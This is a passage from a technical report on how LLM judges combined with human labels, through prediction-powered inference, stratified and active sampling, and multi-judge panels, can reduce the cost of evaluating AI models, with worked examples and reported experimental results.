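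if 0.5 ≤ A ≤ 1 − b, then the label-saving factor is at most 2(1 − b)

Here the comparison is with someone who fails every answer, and the condition means that at least half the answers the judge passes are wrong.

Suppose a model solves only 10% of 10,000 research problems, and the judge from the running example grades its answers. The judge passes 920 of the 1,000 correct answers and 2,700 of the 9,000 wrong ones, so about three quarters of the answers it passes are wrong. Its agreement is 72%. The limit is again 1.8, and the actual factor is 1.18. To escape the limit, a judge would need an agreement above 90% on these problems, so most of the answers it passes would have to be correct.

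### Graded scores

A judge that can express doubt may save more labels than one that must pass or fail every answer. Suppose a judge of the 90% model marks 4% of answers as "unsure", half of which are wrong, and judges the rest correctly. Its factor is 9. If it had to fail those unsure answers instead, it would agree with the ground truth on 98% of all answers, and its factor would be 5.4.

The proof that uses the recalibrated verdict also works for graded scores, with x as the share of correct answers at each grade. Dorner and colleagues define the soft agreement as the expected agreement of the random judge, or 1 − D. They proved that when the soft agreement is no higher than b, ρ² is at most one half and tuned PPI has a factor of at most 2. The condition holds, for example, when at least half the answers at every grade are correct, because the best pass/fail rule is then still to pass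 everything.

For graded scores, Dorner and colleagues' result covers only PPI, not every unbiased method. Three numbers (b, Se and Sp) fully describe a yes/no judge on one model's answers, but a graded score can relate to the truth in far more ways, and the researchers found it extremely hard to prove the result for all unbiased methods.

Large-sample theory fills most of this gap. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, replacing each score with its recalibrated value gives the lowest variance of any asymptotically unbiased estimator of an average. An estimator is asymptotically unbiased if its bias becomes negligible as the sample grows. The remaining variance is the same average squared error as in the proof, so the limit of 2b applies to these estimators too. *A Unified Framework for Semiparametrically Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) derives lower bounds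 of this kind for quantities other than averages.

### Which assumptions an evaluator can drop

Labeling answers chosen uniformly at random is a sensible default because it keeps the estimate valid without any knowledge of the judge, but it can waste labels. With the judge that passes only correct answers, about 240 of 300 random labels would go to passed answers and reveal nothing new. An evaluator who already knew this could label only failed answers and raise the factor from 1.8 to 9, but learning that no passed answer is wrong would itself require labels. Dorner and colleagues note that if an evaluator divides the answers into groups and samples at random within each, the variance limit still applies within every group, but a judge weaker than the model overall may be stronger in some groups. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives a separate limit for designs that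 actively choose which answers to label.

The assumption of unbiasedness is harder to drop. A biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one. If the judge in the running example had a bias of only one point, its raw pass rate on 10,000 answers would be about as accurate as an estimate from 800 random labels. But the evaluator would have to know the bias was this small, and measuring it with a standard error of one point takes about 1,000 labels, more than the verdicts would save. The agreement rate would not be enough to show that the bias is small, since 89.8% agreement allows a bias of up to 10.2 points.

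Estimators with a slight bias that shrinks as the sample grows, such as the bias from estimating the PPI weight, cannot exceed the ceiling either, because the minimum variance that Chen and colleagues derived already applies to them. It excludes only irregular estimators, such as one that always reports 90%, which is perfect if the true score is 90% and useless otherwise.

Dorner and colleagues also treat the judge as a black box. Their limit applies to methods that ignore the content of the questions and do not model how it affects the judge. This is a natural starting point, since nobody has a reliable model of when a judge will err, but an evaluator can relax this assumption by also using facts about the questions, such as their subject.

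Adding a subject or a second judge can raise the factor above the ceiling of 2b in large samples only if it helps the evaluator identify a group of answers that are mostly wrong. The proof is the same as before, except that the recalibrated verdict becomes the probability that an answer is correct given everything the evaluator knows about it. The same limit applies to a panel of judges, whose combined verdicts work like a graded score.

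Knowing the judge's error rates can help much more. Suppose earlier research had established the running example's sensitivity and specificity, each with a standard error of one point, and both rates held for the new model. Combining these estimates with the 300 labels and 9,700 further verdicts would reduce the standard error from 1.47 points to about 1.08, a factor of 2.6. Even rough limits on the error rates may be useful. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes constrained maximum likelihood, which fits the data while keeping some of the unknown quantities within set bounds.

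*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes the general principle that each justified restriction on how scores relate to the truth can lower the minimum variance. One of its restrictions is monotonicity, meaning that answers with higher scores are never worse on average. For yes/no verdicts, monotonicity means only that the judge is no worse than chance, so it adds little. A restriction saves labels only if it is informative, and a false one may bias the estimate.

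The theorem assumes that the evaluator has no information about error rates, which usually comes from other models. This is a natural assumption for a new model, whose mistakes may be unlike those of its predecessors. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* shows the danger of relying on earlier models in a related problem, estimating a model's benchmark score from a tenth of the questions and the results of earlier models. The 2026 paper fitted several methods to weaker models and tested them on the strongest 30%. Averaging the scores on a random sample of questions beat every method except AIPW, which, like PPI, uses the new model's own results to correct its predictions.

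Borrowing can remove the ceiling if the relationship between models is stable enough. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) assumes a particular structure for the judge's bias. Under its conditions, a new model's ranking keeps getting more precise as the evaluator adds verdicts, whereas with tuned PPI the precision would level off.

Finally, Dorner and colleagues restrict their main conclusion to tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Whether this assumption holds depends on the task, so an evaluator cannot choose to drop it. It fails when checking is much easier than answering, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge. In those cases, a judge that is weaker overall may still make few enough errors to save more than half the labels.

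## Label savings measured in experiments

When researchers have labelled a random sample of answers and corrected for judge error, the label-saving factor has usually been well below two. The earliest measurements predate AI judges and used simple automatic metrics. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, collected 10,000 human judgments of summaries and answers to questions, and combined them with metrics such as ROUGE, which counts the words a text shares with a reference answer. Their method, essentially tuned PPI, cut the cost of human evaluation by 7% to 13%, a label-saving factor of 1.08 to 1.15.

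The savings were small partly because the metrics gave many good answers low scores. On the question-answering task, 56% of the distinct answers were correct but scored below one half on ROUGE. For one system, the correlation between ROUGE and human judgment was only 0.31.

The other reason was noise in the labels. A crowdworker's rating is partly the average opinion of all crowdworkers and partly individual variation, which no metric can predict. If γ is the variance of the individual part divided by the variance of the average opinion across answers, and ρ is the metric's correlation with the average opinion, then

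label-saving factor = (1 + γ)/(1 + γ − ρ²)

For judgments of whether an answer was correct, γ was 0.95. At that value, a correlation of 0.31 gives a factor of 1.05, and even a metric that matched the average opinion perfectly would give only 2.05. Chaganty and colleagues estimated that the existing metrics would have reached 1.42 to 1.69 with noise-free human judgments.

Changing the crowdworkers' task helped. When they corrected a summary instead of rating its overall quality, and the researchers measured the amount of editing, γ fell from 1.00 to 0.36 and the factor for one summarisation system rose from 1.06 to 1.15. But the amount of editing a summary needs is not quite the same as its quality, so the new task also changed what the evaluation measured.

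### Experiments with judges from 2024

AI judges saved more labels than word-overlap metrics did. Dorner and colleagues reviewed the first studies to use PPI with AI judges, including 2024 papers by Boyeau, Chatzi, Fisch and their co-authors. In these studies, the effective sample size rarely grew by more than 50% and never doubled.

Dorner and colleagues then measured the factor on three benchmarks. They calculated ρ from all the available labels and verdicts and used it to compute the factor for unlimited verdicts. A real evaluation has a limited number of verdicts, so it would save slightly fewer labels.

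The MMLU experiment pooled all 57 subjects and used the models' recorded answers from the HELM leaderboard. The judge's own answers served as the answer key for its verdicts. The label savings factor was above 2 only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It was below 2 for every other pairing, often far below, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the model, as with GPT-4 judging Llama 3 70B.

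An invented example shows why a somewhat stronger judge may not be enough. Suppose a judge answers 85% of the questions correctly, including 95% of those the evaluated model gets right, and when both are wrong, they choose the same option 60% of the time. If the model's true score is 45%, the factor is 2.9. If it is 80%, the factor is only 1.7. The judge is still more accurate than the model, but it now misses more than half of the questions the model misses, and it marks many of those wrong answers as correct.

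For MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues used published comparisons between six chatbots. The label was the majority verdict of human experts on which of two replies was better, and GPT-4 was the judge. The factor came close to 2 for some chatbots but never reached it. The researchers dropped every comparison that the experts or GPT-4 scored as a tie. These were probably the hardest to judge, so including them would likely have lowered the factor.

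TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The judges here were the top three models on a HELM leaderboard that did not include GPT-4. The factor stayed below 2 even when the strongest model tested, Palmyra X, judged the weakest, Llama 2 7B.

On MMLU, the factor rose for every model when the confidence of the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, served as a graded score, with the probabilities of the four options rescaled to sum to one. It stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly weaker. It slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was five points less accurate than the judge.

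All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's are far stronger. The theorem applies to models of any generation, but the measured factors may not hold for newer ones, since they depend on which mistakes a particular judge and model share.

### Human preferences and newer judges

Savings were smaller when the labels were individual people's preferences. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) estimated the win rate for each pair of chatbots with at least 100 human votes, which gave 121 pairs on Chatbot Arena and 14 on MT-Bench. The judges were GPT-4 and several reward models, which are trained to score replies by how much people would like them. The table gives the average share of labels saved, which equals ρ².

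| Judge | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |

GPT-4's factor was therefore about 1.14 on both benchmarks. Skywork-8B had the highest factor, 1.33 on Chatbot Arena, after further training on votes about other chatbots. An evaluator with 10,000 comparisons who would otherwise buy 300 labels would need 264 with GPT-4 and 227 with the fine-tuned Skywork-8B. At $86 per label, GPT-4 would save about $3,100 and Skywork-8B about $6,300.

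Zhou and colleagues checked these savings by repeatedly drawing small sets of votes and comparing the estimates with the win rate from all the votes. The errors shrank by almost exactly as much as ρ² predicted.

GPT-4 came close to a factor of 2 on MT-Bench in Dorner and colleagues' experiment, but the two studies measured different things. Zhou and colleagues counted a tie as half a win, while Dorner and colleagues dropped ties and took the experts' majority vote, which removes some of the noise. Dorner and colleagues also pooled each chatbot's comparisons against all five opponents. This raises the correlation, because it is easy to tell that a chatbot beats weak opponents more often than strong ones. An evaluator who wants to know which of two similar chatbots people prefer should expect savings closer to 12%.

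Judges released since then are not clearly better at predicting human preferences. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68.3% of comparisons. If the competing models are evenly matched and the judge errs equally in both directions, ρ² is (2 × 0.683 − 1)², or 0.13, which gives a factor of 1.16. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the win rate between Claude 2.1 and a version of GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena. It found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its reasoning turned off, correlated with the human votes no better than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

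A likely explanation is that votes depend partly on personal taste, which even an excellent judge cannot predict. Zhou and colleagues also found that a small reward model saved 10.6% of human votes on Chatbot Arena, but 22.8% of the labels when GPT-4's verdicts replaced the votes. This is consistent with the taste explanation, but the difference may also arise because AI models share preferences with one another.

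None of these experiments found a factor above 2 for a model at least as accurate as its judge. The MKA judge's factor of about 6 is consistent with this, because the judge agreed with experts far more often than the models met the criteria.

### Planning with realistic correlations

The measured correlations are much lower than some planning examples assume. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* gives formulas for the number of human ratings a study needs, but it illustrates them with assumed correlations and does not test a judge. The earlier example, in which a study needs 65 human ratings instead of 200, assumes a ρ² of 0.70. The numbers are very different when Zhou and colleagues' measurements from Chatbot Arena are used with the same 2,000 AI verdicts.

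| Judge | ρ² | Human ratings needed to match 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the example | 0.70 | 65 |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 0.248 | 154 |
| GPT-4 | 0.122 | 178 |

If an evaluator planned for a ρ² of 0.70 and collected 65 ratings, but the judge turned out to be like GPT-4, the evaluator would get the precision of 74 ratings instead of 200. The paper warns of this risk and recommends planning with a cautiously low ρ² or checking a range of values.

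Adding more AI verdicts would help such a study little. In another of the paper's examples, ρ² is 0.1 and the goal is to match the precision of 100 human ratings. Doubling the AI verdicts from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings needed only from 95 to 92.

The correlation can also vary within one study. The paper cites research on empathic communication in which agreement between experts and AI judges, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of the conversations. An evaluator who reports several such scores needs a separate estimate of ρ² for each.

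### Whether several judges help

Adding judges could raise the correlation, since one judge may catch another's mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured how often this happens. Its nine judges included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The ground truth was the majority answer of 100 people.

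For each pair of judges, the study calculated the correlation between their mistakes. The average was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this to the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Here k is the number of judges. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6 effective votes.

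The judges were unanimous on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, only about 0.02% would have been wrong. People disagreed on many of the items, so the majority answer is not always clearly right. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes.

Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven model families had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel of nine.

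The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other sets of sentence pairs and a test of preferences between replies, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Giving more accurate judges more weight hardly helped. But an evaluator needs labels to identify the best judge, so a panel may still be safer than picking one judge without them.

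The study measured the accuracy of majority votes, not label savings, but shared mistakes limit both. Suppose k equally good judges each have a correlation ρ with the labels, and any two judges' verdicts have a correlation c with each other. The average of their verdicts then has a squared correlation with the labels of

kρ²/(1 + (k − 1)c)

Averaging cancels out mistakes that only one judge makes, but not those the judges share. As k grows, the squared correlation approaches ρ²/c, so a larger panel can add less when the judges' verdicts are more alike.

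The table applies this formula to copies of the judge in the running example, with unlimited verdicts. The last column assumes that any two judges' mistakes have a correlation of 0.39, both on correct answers and on wrong ones.

| Number of judges | Factor if mistakes are independent | Factor if mistakes are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 2.19 | 1.67 |
| 9 | 4.57 | 1.86 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.01 |

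With independent mistakes, three such judges would be enough to save more than half the labels. With correlated mistakes, nine are not.

Judges differ in quality and price, and PPI can give each its own weight. Cowen-Breen and colleagues developed a version that also decides how many verdicts to buy from each judge or combination of judges. They tested it with 250 labels on three tasks, and at every budget it gave more precise estimates than any single judge or a fixed combination of all of them. On Chatbot Arena, it relied on Gemini 2.5 Flash with a small verdict budget and used both Gemini models with a large one.

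A judge may also improve if it reasons for longer. On ProcessBench, where the task is to decide whether a mathematical solution contains an error, Cowen-Breen and colleagues stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words of reasoning. The longer it reasoned, the better its verdicts correlated with the labels, although its bias did not consistently shrink. But when the panel of nine judges reasoned step by step about the sentence pairs, their mistakes became more alike, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

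## Choosing which answers people label

The savings measured so far come from labelling answers at random. A random sample represents the whole set fairly, but many of its labels add little information. In the running example, about 257 of the 300 labels fall on answers that the judge passed, and 96.5% of those answers are correct. Since the judge's verdicts are cheap, the evaluator can collect all 10,000 first and use them to decide which answers the experts should label.

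### Stratified sampling

Stratified sampling divides the answers into groups, called strata, and takes a separate random sample from each. The evaluator averages the labels within each stratum, then weights each average by the stratum's share of all the answers. This keeps the estimate unbiased even when one stratum gets far more than its share of the labels. If a stratum contains a share W of the answers, its labels have a standard deviation S, and the experts label m of its answers, then

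variance = sum over the strata of W²S²/m

The simplest plan is proportional allocation, which gives each stratum labels in proportion to its share of the answers. In the running example, using the judge's two verdicts as strata gives a standard error of 1.47 points, the same as tuned PPI with random labels. Tenenbein's method already weights the two groups by their true shares, so fixing the mix in advance barely reduces the error.

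Neyman allocation minimises the variance for a given number of labels. It gives each stratum labels in proportion to W × S, so larger and less predictable strata get more.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers (W) | 0.858 | 0.142 |
| Share correct | 96.5% | 50.7% |
| Standard deviation of a label (S) | 0.184 | 0.500 |
| W × S | 0.158 | 0.071 |
| Labels under proportional allocation | 257 | 43 |
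| Labels under Neyman allocation | 207 | 93 |

Moving 50 labels from passed to failed answers lowers the standard error to 1.33 points and raises the label-saving factor from 1.38 to 1.70.

Neyman allocation requires the evaluator to know S for each stratum before labelling. A poor allocation can be worse than random sampling. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro questions, with 200 labels per audit, and sorted the answers by how confident GPT-5.5 said it was. Giving every stratum the same number of labels produced a typical error of 4.56 points, compared with about 2.8 for 200 random labels by the standard formula. The error was larger because most answers fell into the high-confidence strata, which got too few labels. Proportional allocation reduced the error to 2.46 points, and Neyman allocation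 using the true values of S reduced it only slightly further, to 2.41.

### Stratified prediction-powered inference

An evaluator can also apply PPI within each stratum. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* for judges that are more reliable on some questions than others. A judge may be reliable on the capital of France but less so on whether advice on cooking a hamburger is acceptable. The method calculates a tuned PPI estimate in each stratum, with a separate weight on the judge's verdicts, and combines the estimates according to the strata's sizes. The paper proves that when estimating averages from large samples, the method's variance is no higher than that of ordinary tuned PPI, even with proportional allocation.

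Suppose the questions in the running example are half maths and half law, and the model scores 90% on both. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.95 on maths, but only 0.86 and 0.45 on law. These average to the 0.92 and 0.70 used earlier. With unlimited verdicts, ordinary tuned PPI has a factor of 1.40, as before. Using separate weights for the two subjects raises it to 1.72, because the maths verdicts can get a large weight and the law verdicts almost none. Also moving labels from maths to law, with 98 on maths and 202 on law, raises it to 1.92.

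This judge is much better than the model at maths, so the factor-of-two ceiling doesn't apply there. Dorner and colleagues calculated the factor separately for each of MMLU's 57 subjects to see whether real judges have such strengths.

| Judge | Evaluated model | Subjects with a factor above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Claude | 0 of 57 |
| GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | 0 of 57 |
| Claude | GPT-4 | 6 of 57 |
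| Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 | 1 of 57 |

In the first two rows, where the judge was weaker than the model, the factor varied a great deal between subjects and was usually higher than for the whole benchmark, but it never reached 2. Even with the stronger judges in the last two rows, it rarely exceeded 2. Some MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, so a few of the high values may be due to chance.

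These figures compare stratified PPI with stratified sampling that ignores the judge, so they exclude any gain from stratification itself. They also apply only when the answers to label are chosen at random within each subject. Sorting answers by the judge's verdict and labelling the two groups at different rates can save many more labels, particularly when failures are rare.

### Rare failures

Suppose a model gives 100,000 responses in a safety test and 0.5% of them are unsafe. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.90.

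| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 98,505 | 995 | 99,500 |
| Unsafe | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 98,555 | 1,445 | 100,000 |

The judge agrees with the ground truth on 98.96% of responses, slightly less than the model's true score of 99.5%, so the ceiling applies to random labels, which have a factor of 1.38. The responses that the judge marked unsafe include nine tenths of the truly unsafe ones, but only about four of 300 random labels fall on them.

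Neyman allocation puts 70 labels on the failed responses and 230 on the passed ones. The standard error falls from 0.41 points with labels alone to 0.17, and the factor rises to 6.0, well above the ceiling for labeling randomly chosen responses.

The gain depends heavily on how many failures the judge catches.

| Specificity | Factor with random labels | Factor with Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|
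| 0.90 | 1.38 | 6.0 |
| 0.70 | 1.22 | 2.5 |
| 0.30 | 1.04 | 1.3 |

When the judge misses most of the failures, the missed ones are scattered among the nearly 99,000 responses it passed, and finding them is almost as hard as it would be without a judge.

These textbook calculations assume that the evaluator already knows the judge's error rates. An evaluator who guesses them wrong may lose precision. If the judge catches only 30% of failures and the evaluator uses 80% of the labels on responses the judge marked as failures, the 300 labels give only as much precision as 86 random ones.

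An evaluator who labels only the responses the judge failed will miss the unsafe ones it passed, even though almost all passed responses are safe. With a specificity of 0.30, the evaluator would find an unsafe rate of 0.15%, less than a third of the true rate, and couldn't detect the error from the labelled data.

Sampling some passed responses removes this bias, but it takes many labels to show that missed failures are rare. Even with the better judge, labeling 230 passed responses would reveal no unsafe ones about nine times in ten. The estimate would then be close to 0.45%, and the usual formula would assign no uncertainty to the passed group, even though finding none in 230 is consistent with up to 1.3% of passed responses being unsafe, at 95% confidence. In the remaining cases, finding a single missed failure would add 0.43 percentage points and nearly double the estimate. The factor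 of six therefore describes the average squared error correctly, but an evaluator who has to demonstrate a low failure rate will need more labels than it suggests.

### Active inference

Active inference applies the same idea to individual answers. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, proposed concentrating labels where a model is uncertain and relying on its predictions where it is confident. The method needs a graded score from the judge, such as a 0.8 probability that the answer is correct. Every answer then gets its own probability of being sent to an expert, and the estimate is

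average over all answers of [score + (label − score)/labelling probability]

with the second term counted only for answers that an expert has labelled. The division removes the bias from uneven sampling. If an answer had a 10% chance of getting a label, it represents ten similar answers, so its correction counts ten times. On average, the corrections add up to what they would be if experts had labelled everything, whatever the quality of the judge.

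For a fixed number of labels, the variance is lowest when each answer's probability of being labelled is proportional to the judge's typical error on it, meaning the square root of the expected squared error. If the judge's probabilities are accurate, an answer with a score of p has a typical error of √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.50 for a score of 0.5 and 0.10 for a score of 0.99, so experts should label answers scored 0.5 five times as often as those scored 0.99. Neyman allocation applies the same rule to groups of answers, with one labelling rate for each group.

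### Labelling rates that minimise cost

Active inference originally took the number of labels and verdicts as given. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived how to divide a budget between them. If every answer has the same chance of getting a label, the best rate for a yes/no judge is

labelling rate = √(verdict cost/label cost × (1 − A)/(b(1 − b) − (1 − A)))

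Here 1 − A is the judge's error rate and b(1 − b) is the variance of a label. Experts should label a larger share of answers when verdicts cost more relative to labels or when the judge is wrong more often. If a judge like MKA's is wrong 3.8% of the time on work that meets 66% of the criteria, and a verdict costs a thousandth as much as a label, experts should label one answer in 70.

If the judge's error rate is close to or above the variance of a label, the rule is to ignore the judge and have people label every answer in the sample. That applies to the running example, where the error rate is 0.102 and the variance is 0.090. The rule gives verdicts their full weight, as plain PPI does, and plain PPI also did worse than labels alone in this example. Angelopoulos and colleagues tuned the weight in their experiments only after collecting the labels.

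When the rate can vary between answers, the formula becomes

labelling probability = √(verdict cost/label cost × expected squared error on this answer/(b(1 − b) − average squared error))

Where this exceeds 1, experts should label every such answer, and the evaluator adjusts the rates for the rest. This rule improves on a single rate only if the judge's errors are concentrated in answers that the evaluator can identify beforehand. For yes/no labels, the rule can help only a little if the judge is very accurate, because there are few errors to target.

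In the main experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They took the labelling rules from comparisons between other models. To reach a typical error of five points, active labelling needed about 40% of the budget required with labels alone. On a selection of the easiest and hardest comparisons for the judge, it needed about 50%, but its advantage over a single labelling rate was larger.

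These savings may not carry over to human labels. The trusted label was the majority verdict from ten runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the judge was a small Gemma model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. AI verdicts are probably easier to predict than human votes, as Zhou and colleagues' results also suggested.

The researchers also tested a cold start, where no similar comparisons exist to set the rules. They labelled the first 200 examples in full and used them to estimate the rates. Both rules still beat labels alone, but by less. Active labelling was only slightly better than using the best single rate in one of these tests, where humans had marked whether a system's answers were correct and supported by the documents it cited. A hypothetical rule based on the judge's actual errors often did much better, so the judge's estimate of its own uncertainty was what limited the gains.

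A cold start also uses much of a small label budget. An evaluator with 300 labels who used 200 to set the rates would have only 100 left to allocate with them.

### When the judge is confidently wrong

Active inference is most vulnerable to answers that look right to the judge but are wrong. It rarely sends these answers to experts, and it gives a very large weight to each one that an expert labels as wrong. The estimate is still unbiased, but it varies widely depending on how many of these answers the sample happens to include. They may be common when the model is stronger than the judge, since a judge is likely to accept plausible mistakes on the hardest questions.

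For example, suppose a judge gives 9,000 of 10,000 answers a 99.9% chance of being correct and the other 1,000 a 50% chance. With 300 labels, active inference has people label 1.2% of the first group and 19% of the second. If the judge's confidence is justified, nine of the 9,000 are wrong and the model's true score is 94.9%. If 500 of the 9,000 are wrong, the true score is 90%.

| Method | Standard error if 9 are wrong | Standard error if 500 are wrong |
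|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 1.27 points | 1.73 points |
| Plain PPI with random labels | 0.94 points | 1.58 points |
| Active inference | 0.48 points | 2.07 points |
| Half active, half random | 0.54 points | 1.62 points |

With a trustworthy judge, active inference cuts the standard error by more than half. With an overconfident judge, it does worse than ignoring the judge, because each failure that the judge missed and an expert finds counts as 83 answers. Choosing half of the labeled answers at random loses little of the gain with the trustworthy judge and prevents most of the added error with the overconfident one.

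*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candes, 2025) presents a method for choosing the mix of random and active sampling. The method moves towards random sampling when the judge's uncertainty scores are poor and towards active sampling when they are good.

There is evidence that judges' stated confidence can be badly misleading. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Terra to predict the results of rolling 500 weighted three-sided dice from written descriptions. The model's average stated confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the weighting, but 15 when the description was detailed and the model's predictions were nearly exact. Sending the low-confidence predictions for checking worked no better than choosing predictions at random.

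### Uncertainty that labels can reduce

A judge may be uncertain because it has too little information about what experts would say, or because the experts themselves disagree. Lail separated the two with a statistical model that learns from existing labels how far to trust the judge on each item. More labels reduce only the first kind of uncertainty.

The goal of the test was to predict the distribution of 100 people's labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs. With labels for a tenth of the pairs, choosing pairs by the judge's ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels did about as well. The judge was about equally unfamiliar with all the pairs, so the test couldn't show whether the method can find gaps in a judge's knowledge.

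An evaluator who wants the right label for each item has reason to avoid contested items, but avoiding them can be a mistake when the goal is to estimate a model's average score from single expert opinions. Expert opinions vary more on contested items, and Neyman allocation gives more labels to groups with more variation so that the noise averages out.

Measuring the judge itself also calls for a different choice of labels. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a judge's scores correlate with human ones. The method draws 20 random sets of answers and computes the judge's correlation with other AI models on each. Humans then label the set whose correlation is closest to the one over all the answers. This reduced the estimation error by 18.7% on average compared with a single random set, and needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. The estimate may be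 biased, and the method works only if sets that are typical for the AI models are also typical for humans. It could help an evaluator decide whether a judge is worth using, but the labeled answers are no longer a simple random sample for estimating the evaluated model's score.

### Stratification without a judge

Some of the savings from a complicated design may come from stratification that needs no judge. Grouping answers by subject may save few labels, but grouping them by the evaluated model's own confidence can save more. In Choi and colleagues' audits of GPT-5.5, proportional allocation by stated confidence had a factor of about 1.3 compared with labeling answers at random, close to the 1.38 from the judge in the running example. GPT-5.5's confidence only had to separate answers that were more often right from those that were more often wrong, even if the stated values were inaccurate.

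The same study tested judges by having each of eight models grade the other seven. On MMLU-Pro, only six of the 56 pairings needed fewer labels than random sampling without a judge, and on a benchmark with images, none did. These counts understate what the judges could contribute, because Choi and colleagues used the Rogan–Gladen correction instead of tuned PPI.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* compared simple and complicated designs on three sets of human preferences and on the answers of 19 question-answering systems. The simple design uses the judge's scores only to sort answers into ten groups. People label the same share of each group, and the estimate is the average of their labels. With a quarter of the answers labelled, also using the scores to correct the estimate, through the best fixed PPI-style correction, reduced the mean squared error by only 1.0% to 5.3%, equivalent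 to at most 6% more labels. Answers in the same group have similar scores, so the scores explain little of the remaining variation in human labels.

Unequal allocation had larger effects, both good and bad. It reduced the error on some datasets but increased it where the judge gave confident scores to answers on which human labels varied widely. Cautiously adjusting the allocation based on a pilot reduced the error for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight tests on preferences. With this adjustment, the usual 95% intervals for the question-answering systems contained the true score only 88% to 94% of the time.

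The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. A version of Li and colleagues' robust method beat random labelling for 18 of the 19 systems when both followed the same pilot, but it beat the simple stratified design for only four.

### Using earlier models' results to choose questions

The largest savings from choosing what to label come from a method that uses no judge. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses earlier models' results to choose which benchmark questions to ask a new model. Its method, Factorized Active Querying, learns a set of abilities for each earlier model and a matching set of demands for each question. These predict the probability that a model will answer a question correctly.

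The method starts by estimating that the new model has the average abilities of the earlier ones. After each answer, it updates this estimate and chooses the next question. At first it favours questions that reveal most about the model, and later those whose results are hardest to predict, but every question always has at least a small chance of being chosen. As in active inference, the final estimate averages the predictions and adds reweighted corrections from the actual answers, so it remains unbiased even if the predictions are poor.

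Wu and colleagues tested this on about 4,400 models from a public leaderboard, using the older half to predict the results of the newer half. When the records for the older models were complete, the method needed only a fifth to a quarter as many questions as random sampling to reach the same precision. It was also 1.8 to 2.4 times as efficient as the best competing method. The 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time, with no systematic decline for newer models.

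A factor of four or five is possible because thousands of earlier models have already answered the same questions. When Wu and colleagues kept only 0.1% of those results, most of the advantage disappeared. On a benchmark with no earlier results, they estimated the questions' demands from similar questions elsewhere, and the factor was at most 1.32. They don't expect the method to do better than random sampling when there is no relevant history.

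## Reusing labelled data from other models

Wu and colleagues used earlier models' results to choose questions, but someone still had to label the new model's answers. Shared calibration goes further and needs no labels for the new model. The evaluator measures the judge's sensitivity and specificity once, on a model whose answers experts have already labelled, and applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to the pass rate of every later model. At $86 per label, 300 labels for each of ten models would cost $258,000, and shared calibration would reduce that to about $26,000.

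### The case for reuse

Lee and colleagues argue that a pass rate depends separately on how many answers are correct and on how often the judge passes correct and wrong ones. The number of correct answers changes with every model, but the judge's rates stay the same if the same judge uses the same instructions and its verdicts depend only on whether an answer is correct. They add that teams usually pay for a calibration set in advance and keep it, while new answers to grade keep arriving in batches of varying quality.

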